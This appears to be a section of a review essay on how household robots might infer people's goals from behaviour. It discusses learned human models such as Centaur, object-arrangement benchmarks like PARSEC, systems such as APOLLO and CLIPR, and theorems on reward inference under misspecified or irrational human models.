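The third row is the most impressive, because when one more option was added, a specialised theory did little better than chance (33%). The last row shows an improvement over Llama, but 19% is about what random guessing among five answers would achieve. Centaur can also run through an experiment by itself, with its own earlier choices as input. In a task that distinguishes people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was rewarded, its runs included both types and mixtures of them, as a human group does, rather than just an average of the two.

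Newer evidence suggests that the gains extend to other tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. On experiments outside Centaur's training data, the extra training improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10).

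*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. It adds that Centaur could probably model any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a human produced them. In one of the Centaur paper's tests, the trained model predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. This shows only that training on human choices made Centaur specific to humans, which is compatible with the critics' claim that the same method would have fitted the artificial agent equally well if trained on its moves.

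A robot might not need to model the mechanisms if the predictions were good enough, but it does need a model with a variable for the goal, and Centaur has none. A user could write a possible goal into the instructions, such as "you want your mugs near the kettle", ask for the probability of each choice, and apply Bayes' rule to compare goals. This would work only if the predictions changed with the goal as human behaviour does. Many of the experiments Centaur was trained on, such as those with slot machines and lotteries, give everyone the same goal of winning points or money, so the data may contain little information about how people with different goals behave.

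### General language models as stand-ins for people

Most household robotics systems use an ordinary language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about people but not on psychological experiments. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared such a model's predictions with people's decisions in 9,831 choices between gambles. By the paper's simple standard, a perfectly rational person always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's choices correlated with this standard at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated with the standard at 0.94 and with people's actual choices at only 0.61. When it was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were closer to the human data.

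Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were poor rather than too rational. GPT-4-Turbo's answers looked like a mixture of two patterns, one that used the probabilities as stated and one that ignored them.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference. They told the models which set of objects a person had chosen and had them infer what the person liked, using 47 cases from an earlier psychological study. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with those of human observers at 0.97. This result agrees with the experiments on cookie crumbs, in which observers reasoned as if other people act efficiently. Human judges are therefore a poor check on a language model that interprets somebody's kitchen, because both are likely to make the same mistake.

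Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models a large set of experiments designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, answers became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced, but in tasks about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave the rational answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fits a formula for risky choice to both people and models. When the gambles' odds were stated, GPT-5.1's attitude to risk and its weighting of probabilities were almost identical to the human values. But the model would still be a poor guide to how often people act on their preferences, because its β, the parameter for how reliably a chooser takes the better option, was 1,000 for gains and 802 for losses, compared with 96 and 0.01 for people.

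Language models also differ in their biases, so a designer cannot apply the same correction to all of them. In a betting task, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini were more cautious than people, while Claude and DeepSeek were more inclined to take risks. What a robot infers about its owner could therefore change if the manufacturer switches to another company's language model.

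The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant can make it worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to compare raw models with versions trained to follow instructions, to reason or to handle images, and the trained versions almost always did worse. The average loss is small, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning, but it has grown from one generation to the next. In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the raw models kept getting better at predicting people. The loss was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. The researchers suggest that raw models learn human heuristics from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, training a household robot to reason well may remove what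 it needs to understand its owner's rules of thumb.

Giving the model participants' age, nationality, education and questionnaire results didn't help either. This raised or lowered the accuracy of individual predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

These failures come from the training, not from learning itself. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reports that a language model trained to calculate expected value can predict human choices better than many established theories. It did best when probabilities and amounts appeared in its exercises as often as they do in real life. This fits the ecological view of heuristics, which holds that people's habits of choice reflect the setting where they learned them. On this view, a designer who wanted a learned model of kitchens would have to train it on something that resembles kitchens.

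### Learning from arranged homes

The closest thing to such data is PARSEC, which Ramachandruni and Chernova collected for their object-placing system. It contains 432 arrangements by 72 people, who sorted 93 kinds of household object on a screen. The researchers removed some objects from an arrangement and had each system put them back. The best system put 59% of the objects on the surface the person had chosen. Two other systems based on language models placed 53% and 44% correctly, and the best system without a language model placed 37%. When few objects were already in place, all the systems were better at grouping objects that belong together than at choosing the right surface for them.

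A score of 59% may understate how well the system would serve somebody. Some people keep mugs on either the left or the right shelf, and a robot that picks the other one loses a point even though the owner wouldn't mind. When outside raters compared the system's arrangements with a person's earlier ones, 61% judged them a perfect match in rooms with several kinds of surface, and around 40% in rooms where all the surfaces were alike. But the raters were strangers working from the same arrangements as the robot. Neither measure involves asking the person what the arrangement was for, so PARSEC tests only whether a system can reproduce a placement, not whether it has recovered the person's goal.

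In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 63 people arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rate statements about their reasons. The ratings fell into four groups: fitting things into the space, keeping often-used things within reach, putting related things together, and following common expectations. People rated the first two as most important. They were also more satisfied with arrangements they rated highly on any of the first three, but the link between satisfaction and common expectations was too weak to be sure of.

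People who shared these reasons still arranged their rooms very differently. The average overlap between two people's arrangements was 0.27, where 1 means identical. That is roughly four of the ten objects in each room in the same place.

Fashae and colleagues then turned the four reasons into a reward function:

R(X) = w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + w₃f₃(X) + w₄f₄(X)

Each f scores an arrangement X from 0 to 1 on one of the reasons, and the weights come from the person's questionnaire. A planning program searched for the arrangement with the highest total. The researchers report results for four selected people, two for each room. The program matched 80% and 90% of their placements in the kitchen, and 60% and 40% in the living room. Copying another participant's arrangement would match about half the objects in the kitchen and a little over a third in the living room. One of the program's odd mistakes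 was to put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl for both living-room participants, who had each put it on the sofa.

This is nearer to recovering a goal than anything in PARSEC, because the reward function could in principle rank arrangements nobody has made yet. The score for convenience, for example, subtracts (u − α)² for each object, where u is how often people use it and α is how easy its place is to reach. If Alice uses her mugs more than anything else (u = 1), the penalty is 0.36 for a shelf with α = 0.4 and zero for the most accessible shelf (α = 1), wherever it is in the kitchen. However, the score for fitting into the space is higher when each object is close to where people put it before, so it still depends on past placements. The researchers also used where people had put things to estimate how accessible each place was. If the room changed, the program would need new arrangements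 to work out which shelf was convenient.

The questionnaire has a similar problem. One of its three statements about convenience is about making the most-used items easier to grab, which is a goal. Another is about placing items according to one's everyday routine, which may be only a habit. A person who agrees with both gets a single combined weight.

### When the room changes

As long as the room stays the same, it hardly matters whether a robot has learned Alice's habit or her goal, since either way it puts the mugs in the same cupboard. It matters when the reason for the habit goes away. Suppose the dishwasher moves and Alice keeps putting her six mugs in the old cupboard out of habit, walking six extra steps for each one. A robot that copies her matches all six placements, but leaves her with 36 extra steps on the days when she empties the dishwasher herself. A robot that uses the cupboard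 nearest the dishwasher's new position matches none of them, but would save her the walk. If she instead keeps the mugs in the old cupboard because it is next to the kettle, the second robot puts them where she doesn't want them. Copying matches all six placements whether she acts from habit or preference, so the number of matches can't show which robot she would rather have.

More data from the old kitchen would not help distinguish Alice's wish from her habit. A model trained on placements learns the probability of each place given the objects and the room, and the wish and the habit imply nearly the same probabilities in every training example. Training therefore does not favor either explanation, and the model's behavior in the new room depends on details of its design that are unrelated to Alice.

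Existing tests rarely expose this. Each person in PARSEC arranged all six sets of objects in a single environment. Ramachandruni and Chernova test systems on categories of environment that were missing from their training, but the system still receives data on how the person arranged that environment. The test therefore measures whether the software works in new rooms, but not whether it can predict what a person would want in a room without data on how they arranged it. Fashae and colleagues' participants arranged two rooms each, but the researchers tested the planning program on the same room they had used to estimate its scores.

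### Leaving the mug on the counter

A robot that isn't sure what its owner wants could leave things alone or ask. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (June 2026) introduces APOLLO, a system that can decline to place an object. APOLLO trains a small model on one person's earlier arrangements of one environment. For each object, the model assigns a probability to every surface and to the option "unplaced". If the two most likely options have nearly equal probabilities, APOLLO passes the decision to a language model.

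On PARSEC, APOLLO placed 61% of objects correctly, compared with 59% for Ramachandruni and Chernova's system, and consulted the language model for only 23% of them. PARSEC has no objects that should stay unplaced, so the researchers generated 900 more arrangements by having a language model play people with distinct habits, such as keeping everything within low reach. APOLLO recognised 47% of the objects that these simulated people had left out, compared with 22% for the older system. The older system was slightly better at placing the rest, getting 30% right compared with APOLLO's 25%. These figures are all low, and because a language model made the arrangements, they measure how well each system predicts simulated habits rather than those of real people.

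"Unplaced" also means only that an object doesn't belong in the room, as a vacuum cleaner doesn't belong on a bookshelf. It doesn't cover cases where the owner's preference is unclear. In those cases, APOLLO uses a language model, which has the weaknesses described above, and never asks the owner.

When it is worth asking depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a mug in the right cupboard is worth one point to Alice and a mug in the wrong one costs her three, because she has to hunt for it. Asking her costs 0.2 points for the interruption and always gives the right answer, so it is worth 0.8. If the robot is right with probability p, placing the mug without asking is worth

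p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is more than 0.8 only if p is above 0.95. Before the dishwasher moved, an attachment to the cupboard and a dislike of walking explained Alice's mugs equally well. A robot that considers both goals is therefore 50% sure of each after the move. Placing the mug is worth −1, and the robot should ask.

APOLLO's small model would probably not stop to ask. Every mug it has seen was in the same cupboard, so it would rate that cupboard far more likely than the next option. Its input lists objects and surfaces but not the position of the dishwasher. The model's confidence about where Alice puts things is justified, but to decide when to ask, a robot needs to represent uncertainty about why she puts them there, which a system that represents only placements cannot do.

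Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) take a more direct approach in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*. Their system, CLIPR, starts by asking the user questions in a short conversation, which it summarises as plain-language rules such as "always serve drinks cold". It then tracks how often the user accepts its decisions and asks again if acceptance drops unexpectedly. It changes a rule only if the new version does at least as well on the decisions the user has already judged.

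In a version of Housekeep, a benchmark about tidying a simulated home, CLIPR chose the preferred place 48% of the time, compared with 44% for the best competing method. That test simulated users from preference profiles the researchers had made up. With 30 real participants and decisions about food and drink, CLIPR was right 84% of the time in familiar situations and 87% in unfamiliar ones, which involved new objects, new company or no kitchen. Rules written by one language model often worked for another. Of the 30 participants, 29 agreed that the rules represented their preferences.

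This is the best evidence in this group that a system can carry a real person's preferences into a new setting, though it comes from conversation rather than from observing a room. Turning the conversation into rules can discard the reasons behind them. In one exchange, the user explains that she is on a diet and likes sweet things, so she prefers fruit to chips. The resulting rule is to prefer healthier snacks, with no mention of the diet. Once the diet ends, the rule will be wrong, and CLIPR, which assumes stable preferences, will detect this only when she starts rejecting its choices. A rival system that kept the whole conversation did much worse than CLIPR in familiar situations, at 70%, but reached 85% in unfamiliar ones, where the difference between them was not statistically significant. Keeping the user's reasons may help in cases the rules don't cover.

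### What the data would have to contain

On the four tests for a human model, learned models have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the theories in the preceding sections. They do best at predicting individual choices in a familiar setting, where Centaur beat the specialised theories in all but one experiment. Centaur has also been tested in an unusually broad range of new settings, although changing an experiment's cover story is a milder test than changing the kitchen someone works in. The household systems start from an arranged room, whereas the methods based on limited thinking or sets of rules have so far learned only from choices or actions.

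Learned models of people do worst at separating a person's goal from the rule of thumb the person follows. Centaur and the systems tested on PARSEC have no separate term for a goal. Shah and colleagues' planner has one, but could estimate it correctly only when rewards were known or people were assumed to be near-optimal. Fashae and colleagues used a questionnaire to set the goal term in their model.

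Judging by the planner that learned from known rewards, a network learning how people get from goals to rooms would need rooms from people whose goals had been established in another way. It would also need several rooms from each person, so that a habit formed in one could fail in another. The closest data so far come from Fashae and colleagues, whose 63 participants each arranged two rooms and explained their reasons. In a follow-up, researchers could move the dishwasher, have the same people arrange the kitchen again, and then ask whether they want anything moved.

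## Can goals be separated from decision rules by observation alone?

Researchers would not need to ask people what they want if watching them for long enough revealed it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching is never enough without further assumptions. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner. An observer can at best learn her whole policy π, and a pair explains that policy if

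p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. For example, a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal.

Suppose Alice wants her mugs near the kettle but follows a rule of putting them in the nearest cupboard. At least five pairs of a goal and a decision rule would explain everything she does with the mugs.

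| What Alice wants | How she acts | What a robot serving this goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Mugs near the kettle | Follows the rule whatever she wants | Move the mugs to the kettle |
| Mugs far from the kettle | Follows the rule whatever she wants | Keep the mugs away from the kettle |
| To do exactly what she does | Plans perfectly | Copy her |
| To avoid everything she does | Always picks the worst action | Anything she wouldn't do |
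| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Anything at all |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. The perfect planner gets one point for the action Alice takes in each situation and nothing for any other. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives a pair that predicts the same actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar trick for noisy behaviour, where setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it makes the noisy-optimal model fit perfectly.

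Suppose a robot in this position has to put a mug in one of two cupboards, and Alice gains a point if it picks the right one and loses a point if it picks the wrong one. If the robot always chooses the left cupboard, she may end up two points worse off than she could have been. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to one point, half of the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that no strategy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst case when any reward is possible.

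### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. For any pair that explains Alice, running the planner on the reward gives her policy, so a program for the pair needs only a little more code to produce the policy. The degenerate pairs need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, such as "one point for doing this", so no other pair can have a much shorter program.

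The true pair is probably much longer, because it must also specify which of Alice's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something, and in one experiment the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann call this step a conjecture, which they argue for but don't prove.

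If they are right, a simplicity prior could heavily penalise the true pair. Suppose Alice's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a degenerate pair takes 1,020 and the true pair takes 1,200. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so it favours the degenerate pair over the true one by 2¹⁸⁰ to 1.

Excluding the degenerate pairs would still leave the true pair's mirror image, which differs from it by two minus signs. Counting a program's running time doesn't help either, and neither does limiting the complexity of the reward or the planner alone. The pair in which Alice wants nothing has the simplest possible reward, and the pair in which she wants to do exactly what she does has a very simple planner. Simplicity can still help an observer choose between rules that predict different behaviour, as it does in ROTE, but every pair in the table predicts the same behaviour.

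### One room instead of every choice

The theorem assumes that the observer knows what Alice would do in every possible situation. A robot that sees one room knows far less. Suppose the dishwasher could stand beside any of Alice's four cupboards, and her policy determines where the mugs go in each case, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible policies. Finding the mugs beside the dishwasher in its current position eliminates three quarters of them, but 64 remain, and each of those is compatible with every goal.

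RLSP can infer a reward from one room because its designers chose in advance features that exclude a reward for that exact room and a human model that fixes the planner. The features alone would not be enough, because they still allow a pair in which both the true planner and the true reward are negated. The rule-based likelihood described earlier also depends on prior assumptions, because an observer can't calculate it without the weights P(h | θ, e).

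### Deciding what counts as a mistake

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions* that they can't have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

In their example, Alice holds a full house in a poker game. Bob can beat her only with the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he does. Either goal could explain the call, even though they are opposites.

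Most of us would settle the question by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, hardly noticing our assumption that she doesn't reverse her way of choosing whenever the cards are visible. Looking inside her decision process could also help, since she calculates either from the cards or from Bob's manner, but an observer would have to work out which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

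Even a loose assumption can be very useful, as assuming near-optimality was for the network that learned people's planners. Cases where people disagree about what counts as a mistake are harder. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Some owners will therefore disagree with any standard of error that a designer builds into a robot.

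### Limiting the set of rules

A robot could instead consider only planners for which psychologists have evidence. In many experiments on heuristics, participants earned money for correct answers, so researchers could compare what people did with what they were presumably trying to do. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the researchers assumed that people wanted the money. That assumption is mild, and a robot could use the researchers' findings in cases where it doesn't know the goal. The remaining risk is that people use different rules in different settings, such as when arranging a kitchen and when picking shares.

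A limited set can still be too large. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who compare two options, and allows for both inattention and defaults. In its model, a person who chooses the first option with probability q has

ln(q / (1 − q)) = β · (v₁ − v₂) + η

where v₁ and v₂ are what the options are worth to her, β is how much attention she pays to the difference and η is her pull towards a default. Suppose Alice uses the old cupboard and not the new one 88% of the time, which makes the left side equal to 2. With β = 1, she may prefer the old cupboard by two points and have no default. She may also be indifferent with a default of 2, or prefer the new cupboard by three points with a default of 5. More observations of the same choice would only measure the 88% more precisely.

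If the observer rules out defaults, Alice must prefer the old cupboard. The strength of her preference is still unclear, since a four-point preference with β = 0.5 gives the same result as a one-point preference with β = 2. Each restriction answers one question, and the observer has to justify it on grounds other than the observed choices.

Observation can at least refute some restrictions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers people who maximise their reward minus a cost of paying attention. It gives a list of linear inequalities that their choices across two or more environments must satisfy. If a person's choices violate any of these inequalities, this kind of resource rationality cannot explain them. If the choices satisfy all the inequalities, it can explain them, but other theories might too.

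Armstrong and Mindermann are doubtful about using resource rationality in this way. One could use it to reinterpret many biases as good solutions to problems in an ancestral environment, but they object that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would wrongly assume that people's goals roughly match evolutionary fitness.

### Asking Alice

An answer to a question is behaviour, so the theorem covers it too. A planner could produce the sentence "I like my mugs there" whatever the speaker wanted. To learn anything from Alice's answer, a robot has to assume that her answers depend on what she wants at least some of the time.

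This assumption doesn't have to be very strong. Suppose the dishwasher has moved, Alice still puts her mugs in the old cupboard, and the robot thinks she is equally likely to want them there or to be acting from habit. The robot asks whether it may move the mugs, and she agrees. If people acting from habit would agree 80% of the time, and people who like their mugs where they are would agree 20% of the time out of politeness, her answer makes habit four times as likely as preference.

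People's reports of their own goals can be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their values, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people for a related reason. Any errors in real people's reported goals would have become errors in the standard they used to judge every method. Reports are therefore most useful for specific questions that a person can easily answer, such as whether she would mind if someone moved the mugs, and less reliable as a complete account of what she wants.

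### What a change of setting adds

Even an observer with the correct human model can't fully determine the reward from behaviour in one setting. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result for the noisy-optimal model. Suppose Alice gains ten points whenever she enters the kitchen and loses ten whenever she leaves it. If she doesn't discount later rewards, these points cancel out on every round trip and needn't affect what she does. More generally, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ doesn't change her behaviour. Here Φ assigns any number to each state, and γ is the discount factor.

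Too few options cause a similar problem. According to *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), an observer cannot recover the weights on d features from one fixed situation if the player has d or fewer actions. With four cupboards, an observer can learn at most three differences in value, too few to find the weights on five features, however often Alice puts a mug away.

A second setting can resolve these ambiguities if the human model is already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2021 proof that, given such a model, an observer who sees a person in two environments can identify her reward up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. If the planner can be anything, it can respond differently to each kitchen, so a second kitchen only makes the policy longer, and all five pairs in the table would still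 fit.

With a limited set of explanations, some changes are far more informative than others. Suppose Alice's kettle and dishwasher both stand beside the cupboard where she keeps her mugs. She may want the mugs near the kettle, follow a rule of using the cupboard nearest the dishwasher, or use that cupboard out of habit. If these explanations are equally likely, the robot needs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to identify the right one. If each explanation predicts her behaviour without error, moving the dishwasher beside another cupboard provides 0.92 bits on average, because the wish and the habit still predict the same cupboard. Moving the dishwasher and the kettle beside two other cupboards provides all 1.58 bits, because each explanation predicts a different cupboard.

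As before, no such move can separate the habit from a wish for that particular cupboard.

### Choosing a setting that reveals people's limits

*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to choose tests of how people think. In the task, a person chooses a path through a branching tree. She can click on a node to see whether it adds or subtracts two or four points, but she loses one point for each click. The researchers simulated people who planned one, two or three steps ahead and remembered the last two or the last five values they had seen. For each tree, the researchers calculated how much an observer could expect to learn about these limits from a person's clicks and choices.

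Everyone behaved alike in a tree with two levels, so an observer trying to identify the right one of the six combinations of planning and memory would succeed 17% of the time, the same as by guessing. The success rate rose to 65% with three levels, 80% with four and 88% with five. The smaller trees often gave more information per click, so Dubey and colleagues conclude that no single tree is best for every purpose.

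One of their examples is misleading. They report that the algorithm perfectly identified people with the shortest plans and the smaller memory when it used the two-level tree, and suggest that small environments suit simple strategies. But that tree provided almost no information, and the algorithm's overall accuracy was one in six, the same as it would get by putting everybody in that group.

Dubey and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate how informative each tree is, because the exact calculation is slow. The network ranked the four trees correctly, but the much simpler method of ranking them by size did too. A network might be more useful for kitchens, where nobody knows in advance which change matters most.

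The people in this study were simulated, and the observer knew what they wanted. The method therefore finds settings that reveal limits on thinking, but nobody has yet shown that it can find ones that separate goals from rules. To do this, a robot would need a list of possible goals and rules, with a prediction for each, and would have to weigh the information it would gain against the nuisance of moving Alice's dishwasher.

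### When a small error in the model matters

Any practical method has to assume a model of human behaviour, and that model will be at least slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions can vary continuously, the squared error in the inferred reward weights can exceed half its maximum even if the person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model.

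In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer wants to know whether she likes low or high numbers. She likes low ones, but people with this taste also greatly overrate a tiny interval around 1. The observer sees her pick 1 and wrongly infers that she likes high numbers, because the observer's model is almost exactly right about her behaviour in general but wrong about this one choice.

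Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely, since they designed the quirk to fall exactly where the data were. They also identify a condition under which it cannot happen:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred weights θ̃ and the true weights θ*. D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour in the situations she encounters. If D halves, the upper limit on the squared distance also halves.

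The number c comes from the condition, called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to bend downwards by at least a fixed amount as the weights change. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as a weight rises, it can't become more likely again as that weight keeps rising. Hong and colleagues show that the condition can fail even in a grid of nine squares, where going up is best if the goal is worth a little or a lot, but not if it is worth a moderate amount.

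Rules of thumb can break the condition too. If Alice uses the nearest cupboard whatever she wants, the probability of each placement stays constant as her wishes change. There is then no bend, so c would have to be zero, and the formula gives no limit on the error. A satisficer's choices stay the same until her standard passes some threshold and then jump, which also violates the condition. The reassuring theorem therefore doesn't cover these two rules from earlier sections.

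Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and found that small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them and blended it with a near-optimal player. The closer this blend came to the human players, the better it worked as a model for inferring where the pad was. The data came from real people, but the researchers pooled all ten into one policy and inferred only a single number.

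### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which modelling errors still allow an observer with unlimited data to infer an acceptable reward. They use two standards. The weaker one requires the same behaviour to be best under the inferred reward and the true reward, and the stronger one requires all possible behaviour to rank in the same order under both.

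The assumption that people are perfectly optimal tolerates no errors by either standard. By the weaker standard, the noisy-optimal model tolerates many kinds of error, including ones that don't follow the softmax formula. It gives the right result for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. But if Alice wants her mugs near the kettle and puts 90% of them beside the dishwasher, her most frequent action isn't the best one, and the guarantee no longer applies. By the stronger standard, the noisy-optimal model tolerates only a wrong value of β.

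None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong assumption about how actions change the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the resulting errors can be large even if the mistake is arbitrarily small.

Suppose Alice gains 990 points on entering a room and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. If her discount factor is 0.99, the discounted loss is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 points when she enters, so she is indifferent to the visit. If her discount factor is 0.98, the discounted loss is only 980, so she gains ten points by entering. An observer whose estimate of the discount factor is off by 0.01 may therefore confuse indifference with a definite preference. Multiplying the rewards by 100 would increase the ten-point gain to 1,000.

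Few people have preferences like this, and Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible rewards might avoid the problem. RLSP excludes this example because its reward depends on the state of the room, not on the move from one state to another. But a small error in the discount rate might still be harmful for RLSP, and the designer also has to make sure that the allowed rewards include the true one.

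Skalse and Abate also criticise the way Hong and colleagues measure errors. If two sets of weights are both tiny, they can be very close together and still make opposite behaviours optimal. Skalse and Abate's own measure compares how two rewards rank all behaviour. By that measure, the noisy-optimal model can't guarantee a small error in the reward, even if the person's behaviour differs only minutely from what the model predicts. For instance, at β = 1, Alice uses the left cupboard 50.25% of the time if she prefers it by a hundredth of a point, and 49.75% of the time if she prefers the right one by as much. A slight disturbance could make one preference look like the other.

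For a household robot, this error may not matter much, since Alice barely cares which cupboard it chooses. The measure ignores the strength of wishes, so reversing a weak wish counts as much as reversing a strong one. The errors about discounting and how the world works are more worrying, because they can affect wishes of any strength.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more favourable result, but assumes that a person's behaviour in several environments fits a reward close to their true one, as it might for someone slightly mistaken about her task. Under this assumption, the inferred reward carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. A habit that outlives its purpose doesn't meet the assumption, because the reward that would explain the habit may be far from anything the person wants.

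### How much does a wrong β matter?

With unlimited data, a wrong β does little harm because it multiplies all the inferred weights by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. With little data, it can matter a great deal. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues simulated robots that learned from only five pieces of feedback. They found that overestimating people's reliability led to much worse results, while underestimating it did relatively little damage.

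A high β makes mistakes look almost impossible. If Alice puts a mug in a cupboard that is two points worse than another, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−2β). This is about 14% with β = 1 but only 1 in 22,000 with β = 5, so a robot that assumes β = 5 will abandon the true reward after a single such mistake.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β beforehand by giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursue it. This improved the results even when the simulated people had systematic biases that the model left out. It would help less with a rule that causes the same mistake repeatedly, because the model counts each repetition as new evidence. After six mugs, the probability of the true reward is at most exp(−12), or about 1 in 160,000, even with β = 1.

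### When a bias reveals more than good planning

A systematic error can also help an observer infer a person's goals, if the observer understands the error. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect planning, including random noise, optimism and several forms of short-sightedness, in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards. For seven of the eight, at some strength, an observer who knew the bias learned more about the simulated person's goals than from a perfect planner. Other strengths, especially extreme ones, often made inference harder.

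Noise is the simplest case. A perfect planner chooses the better of two cupboards every time, whether it is better by one point or by three. With β = 1, Alice chooses it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so an observer can infer the strength of her preference from how often she makes mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies the same logic to people who are still learning a task. An observer that assumes only that they will eventually do nearly as well as possible may never find out how they rank the worse options, because they stop trying those options.

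Short-sightedness, by contrast, can make preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her preferences were. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't. An observer had to infer which of four possible sets of preferences a driver had. It typically gave the true set a probability of 50% after watching a driver with the shortest plans, and 25% after watching the driver with the longest plans, the same probability it started with.

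The advantage disappears if the observer uses the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues interpreted biased people with the noisy-optimal model, their inferences could be worse than if they had ignored the behaviour altogether. But a rough model of the bias often gave much better results than the noisy-optimal model, even when the observer didn't know the bias's strength or mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another.

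These people were all simulated planners with a fault in their calculations, so the results don't apply directly to rules of thumb. But the principle carries over, because behaviour is informative about a goal if it changes with that goal. For example, once the robot knew that Alice is a satisficer who starts from the left, the location of her biscuit tin gave odds of 37 to 1 that she wants biscuits near the kettle rather than away from it. If she were noisily optimal, the same location would give odds of less than 3 to 1. The location of her mugs is uninformative, because the nearest-cupboard rule doesn't depend on what she wants.

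## Does a person who follows a rule have a goal behind it?

Nearly all the methods described so far assume that Alice wants something and that the difficulty is finding out what. But a machine can look purposeful without wanting anything. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a robot that moves forward, scans the scene with a camera and fires a laser at whatever looks blue enough. Anyone watching would say that it wants to get rid of blue objects. But when a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, the robot shoots at the hologram every time and leaves the projector alone. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, the robot doesn't resist or correct for the lens, and starts shooting at yellow things.

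Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". He regards it as overfitting to give the robot a more elaborate goal that fits the observations, such as minimising whatever looks blue through the current lens except holograms. An observer overfits in the same way by adding a term to Alice's reward whenever her mugs turn up somewhere unexpected.

People sometimes behave like this robot. Suppose Alice used the old cupboard only to save steps. If she keeps using it after the dishwasher has moved, she is acting like the robot when it shoots at the hologram. She may keep doing so even if she knows better. Alexander gives his robot a side module with human intelligence, which understands holograms and may be ashamed of the wasted shots, but the firing program doesn't use the module's output.

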